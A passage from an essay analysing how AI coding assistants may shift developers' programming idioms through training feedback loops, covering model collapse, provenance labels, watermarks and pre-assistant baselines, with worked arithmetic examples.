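Developers' choice of programming language may also be shifting. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most-used language on GitHub. TypeScript lets programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds, which gives a model more information. GitHub argues that developers come to prefer whatever the assistant makes easy, and calls this a "convenience loop". This resembles an induced preference shift, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. Popular frameworks that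 start new projects in TypeScript could also have caused the rise, and GitHub doesn't compare the results with developers who didn't use AI. As noted earlier, Copilot users in early 2022 accepted fewer suggestions in TypeScript than in Python or JavaScript, although the models have changed a great deal since.

### When models learn from their own output

The bias formula describes one round of the loop. Over several rounds, the effect depends on how each model differs from its corpus. Suppose first that each later model exactly copies the idiom rates in the latest code, and that people keep using B in 40% of cases. The first model uses B in 70% of cases and brings new code to 49%. The second model then uses B in 49% of cases and brings new code down to 42.7%, and the third brings it down to 40.8%. The bias fades because people still write 70% of the code.

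Training on acceptance could keep the preference for B from fading. Suppose developers accept B slightly more often or check it less, so the reward raises each model's use of B 21 percentage points above the rate in its training corpus. The model then stays at 70% B and new code at 49%. If AI's share of the code later doubles from 30% to 60% and the 21-point increase persists, new code eventually settles at 71.5% B and the model at 92.5%, even though people still use B 40% of the time.

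But people read this code and may come to write like it. Suppose that each round, their rate of using the idiom moves a tenth of the way toward the rate in new code. If AI writes 30% of new code, the rate there stays about 9 points above theirs, so theirs rises by about 0.9 points a round and doesn't catch up until the idiom is nearly universal. If a designer recalculates the baseline from recent code every round, the penalty stays small because the baseline moves with the developers.

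This is a separate problem from model collapse, in which models get worse by training on their own output. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) traces the systematic study of collapse to experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. Their models first drifted from the true distribution of the data and later lost rare cases. An idiom that appears in one of every thousand loops has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand loops, and a model trained only on a sample without the idiom cannot learn it. Real corpora are much larger, so common idioms are safe, but a convention that only a few projects follow could disappear.

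A common reply is that companies keep their human data when they add generated data, which limits the damage. The arithmetic above supports this for idioms, since the bias faded as long as the models only copied and people kept writing most of the code. The experiments by Shumailov's team also suggest that the way to prevent collapse is to add fresh human data regularly. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on human text, had it continue human-written openings, and trained the next generation on the results. They propose detecting generated text as the remedy.

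Unlike ordinary text, code can be tested automatically. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* argues for admitting generated code to the training set only if it compiles or executes correctly, instead of letting an AI model judge its own work. This should keep out broken code, but the loop and the compact form both run, so the filter would still let the corpus drift from one idiom to the other. The baseline could shift in this way even while models kept improving on every benchmark.

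### Finding code that assistants haven't influenced

The simplest remedy is to use a corpus from before assistants were common, as Daniotti and colleagues did when they took human examples from 2018. Such a corpus gives an estimate of how people wrote without assistants' influence. But languages and habits would have changed since then anyway, and snake_case was already becoming more common. A penalty tied to 2018 code would treat those changes as harm. A designer could extrapolate from the earlier trend, but the estimate would become less reliable every year.

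A repository's creation date doesn't reliably date its code. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped repositories by creation date but analysed the code that was there when they downloaded it. The latest commit fell in the same quarter as the creation date in only about 68% of the repositories they checked for the diversity analysis. A dated corpus should therefore use the version of each file that existed at the time, though commit dates may also be wrong because programmers can set them to whatever they like.

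Provenance labels would record which lines an assistant wrote. The census of agents calls for a standard way to do this in commits, and an editor plugin is well placed to supply the information, since it knows when the developer pressed Tab. With reliable labels, a designer could measure a and m and recover the human rate from the corpus rate c:

h = (c − am) / (1 − a)

In the example, this gives (49 − 21)/0.7 = 40%. If only a third of the AI code were labeled, the designer would estimate a as 10% and get 46.7%, so most of the bias would remain. Developers also edit the suggestions they accept, so someone would have to decide when an edited suggestion counts as the developer's own code.

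A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves by favouring certain words where several would do. It would survive copying between projects, which a label might not. But short completions offer few free choices, and automatic formatting or renaming could erase the pattern. The free choices in code are also largely idiomatic, such as variable names, so a watermark that relied on them would change how often developers saw each idiom.

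Assistant-free samples don't require detecting AI-written code, because developers write them with the tool switched off. They are the best way to measure h today, but like any test with the assistant off, they show current preferences, not the no-assistant baseline. Accurate labels have the same limit, because removing every AI-written line from the corpus would still leave the lines that people wrote after learning from the assistant.

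A designer would probably do best to combine old code with new assistant-free samples. If programmers chose the compact form 40% of the time in 2018 and now choose it 50% of the time in assistant-free code, assistants have moved them toward it by at most 10 points, unless they would otherwise have moved away from it. The trend in the old code could help estimate how much of the change came from assistants.

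### Changes that spread between developers

The method of Carroll and colleagues simulates one user at a time and assumes that the policy influences her only through what it shows her. This assumption suits viewers of a video feed better than programmers, who have to work with each other's choices.

Suppose ten developers share a project and all use the assistant. Using it shifts each developer's preference for the compact form by 4 points, and reading code from her nine colleagues shifts it by another point per colleague, for a total of 13. If the designer simulates her with and without the assistant but keeps her colleagues' code the same in both simulations, their influence cancels out. The estimated shift is then 4 points, and the penalty misses the other 9.

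The recipe experiment by Borg and colleagues suggested that such influence is possible, and public projects provide some further evidence. Tamura and Tsugawa linked GitHub users who had contributed to the same repository, and found that in five of the six languages studied, directly linked users named things more similarly than users two or three links apart. The study doesn't show whether this is because programmers learn names from their collaborators, choose collaborators who work as they do, or share code with them.

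A designer could capture the influence within a team by simulating all its members together, or by assigning whole teams to the same assistant in an experiment. Influence through public code is harder to capture, because one developer's accepted lines make almost no difference to a corpus of millions of repositories. A penalty calculated for one user would therefore include almost nothing for that user's effect on everyone else, yet the accepted lines of all users together produced the 9-point bias in the example.

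No single company can fully correct this either. Code accepted from one company's assistant can end up in the training data of another's, and the second company cannot apply its penalty to the first company's assistant. An experiment that compares two models built from the same base would also miss the effect, because both models would have learned the same idioms from the same public code.

Even as projects became more alike overall, those whose owners were closely connected through collaboration kept more of their naming style in common. A team's own code from before it adopted an assistant may therefore be a better baseline than the public average, because it is free of the assistant's influence and reflects conventions that the average hides.
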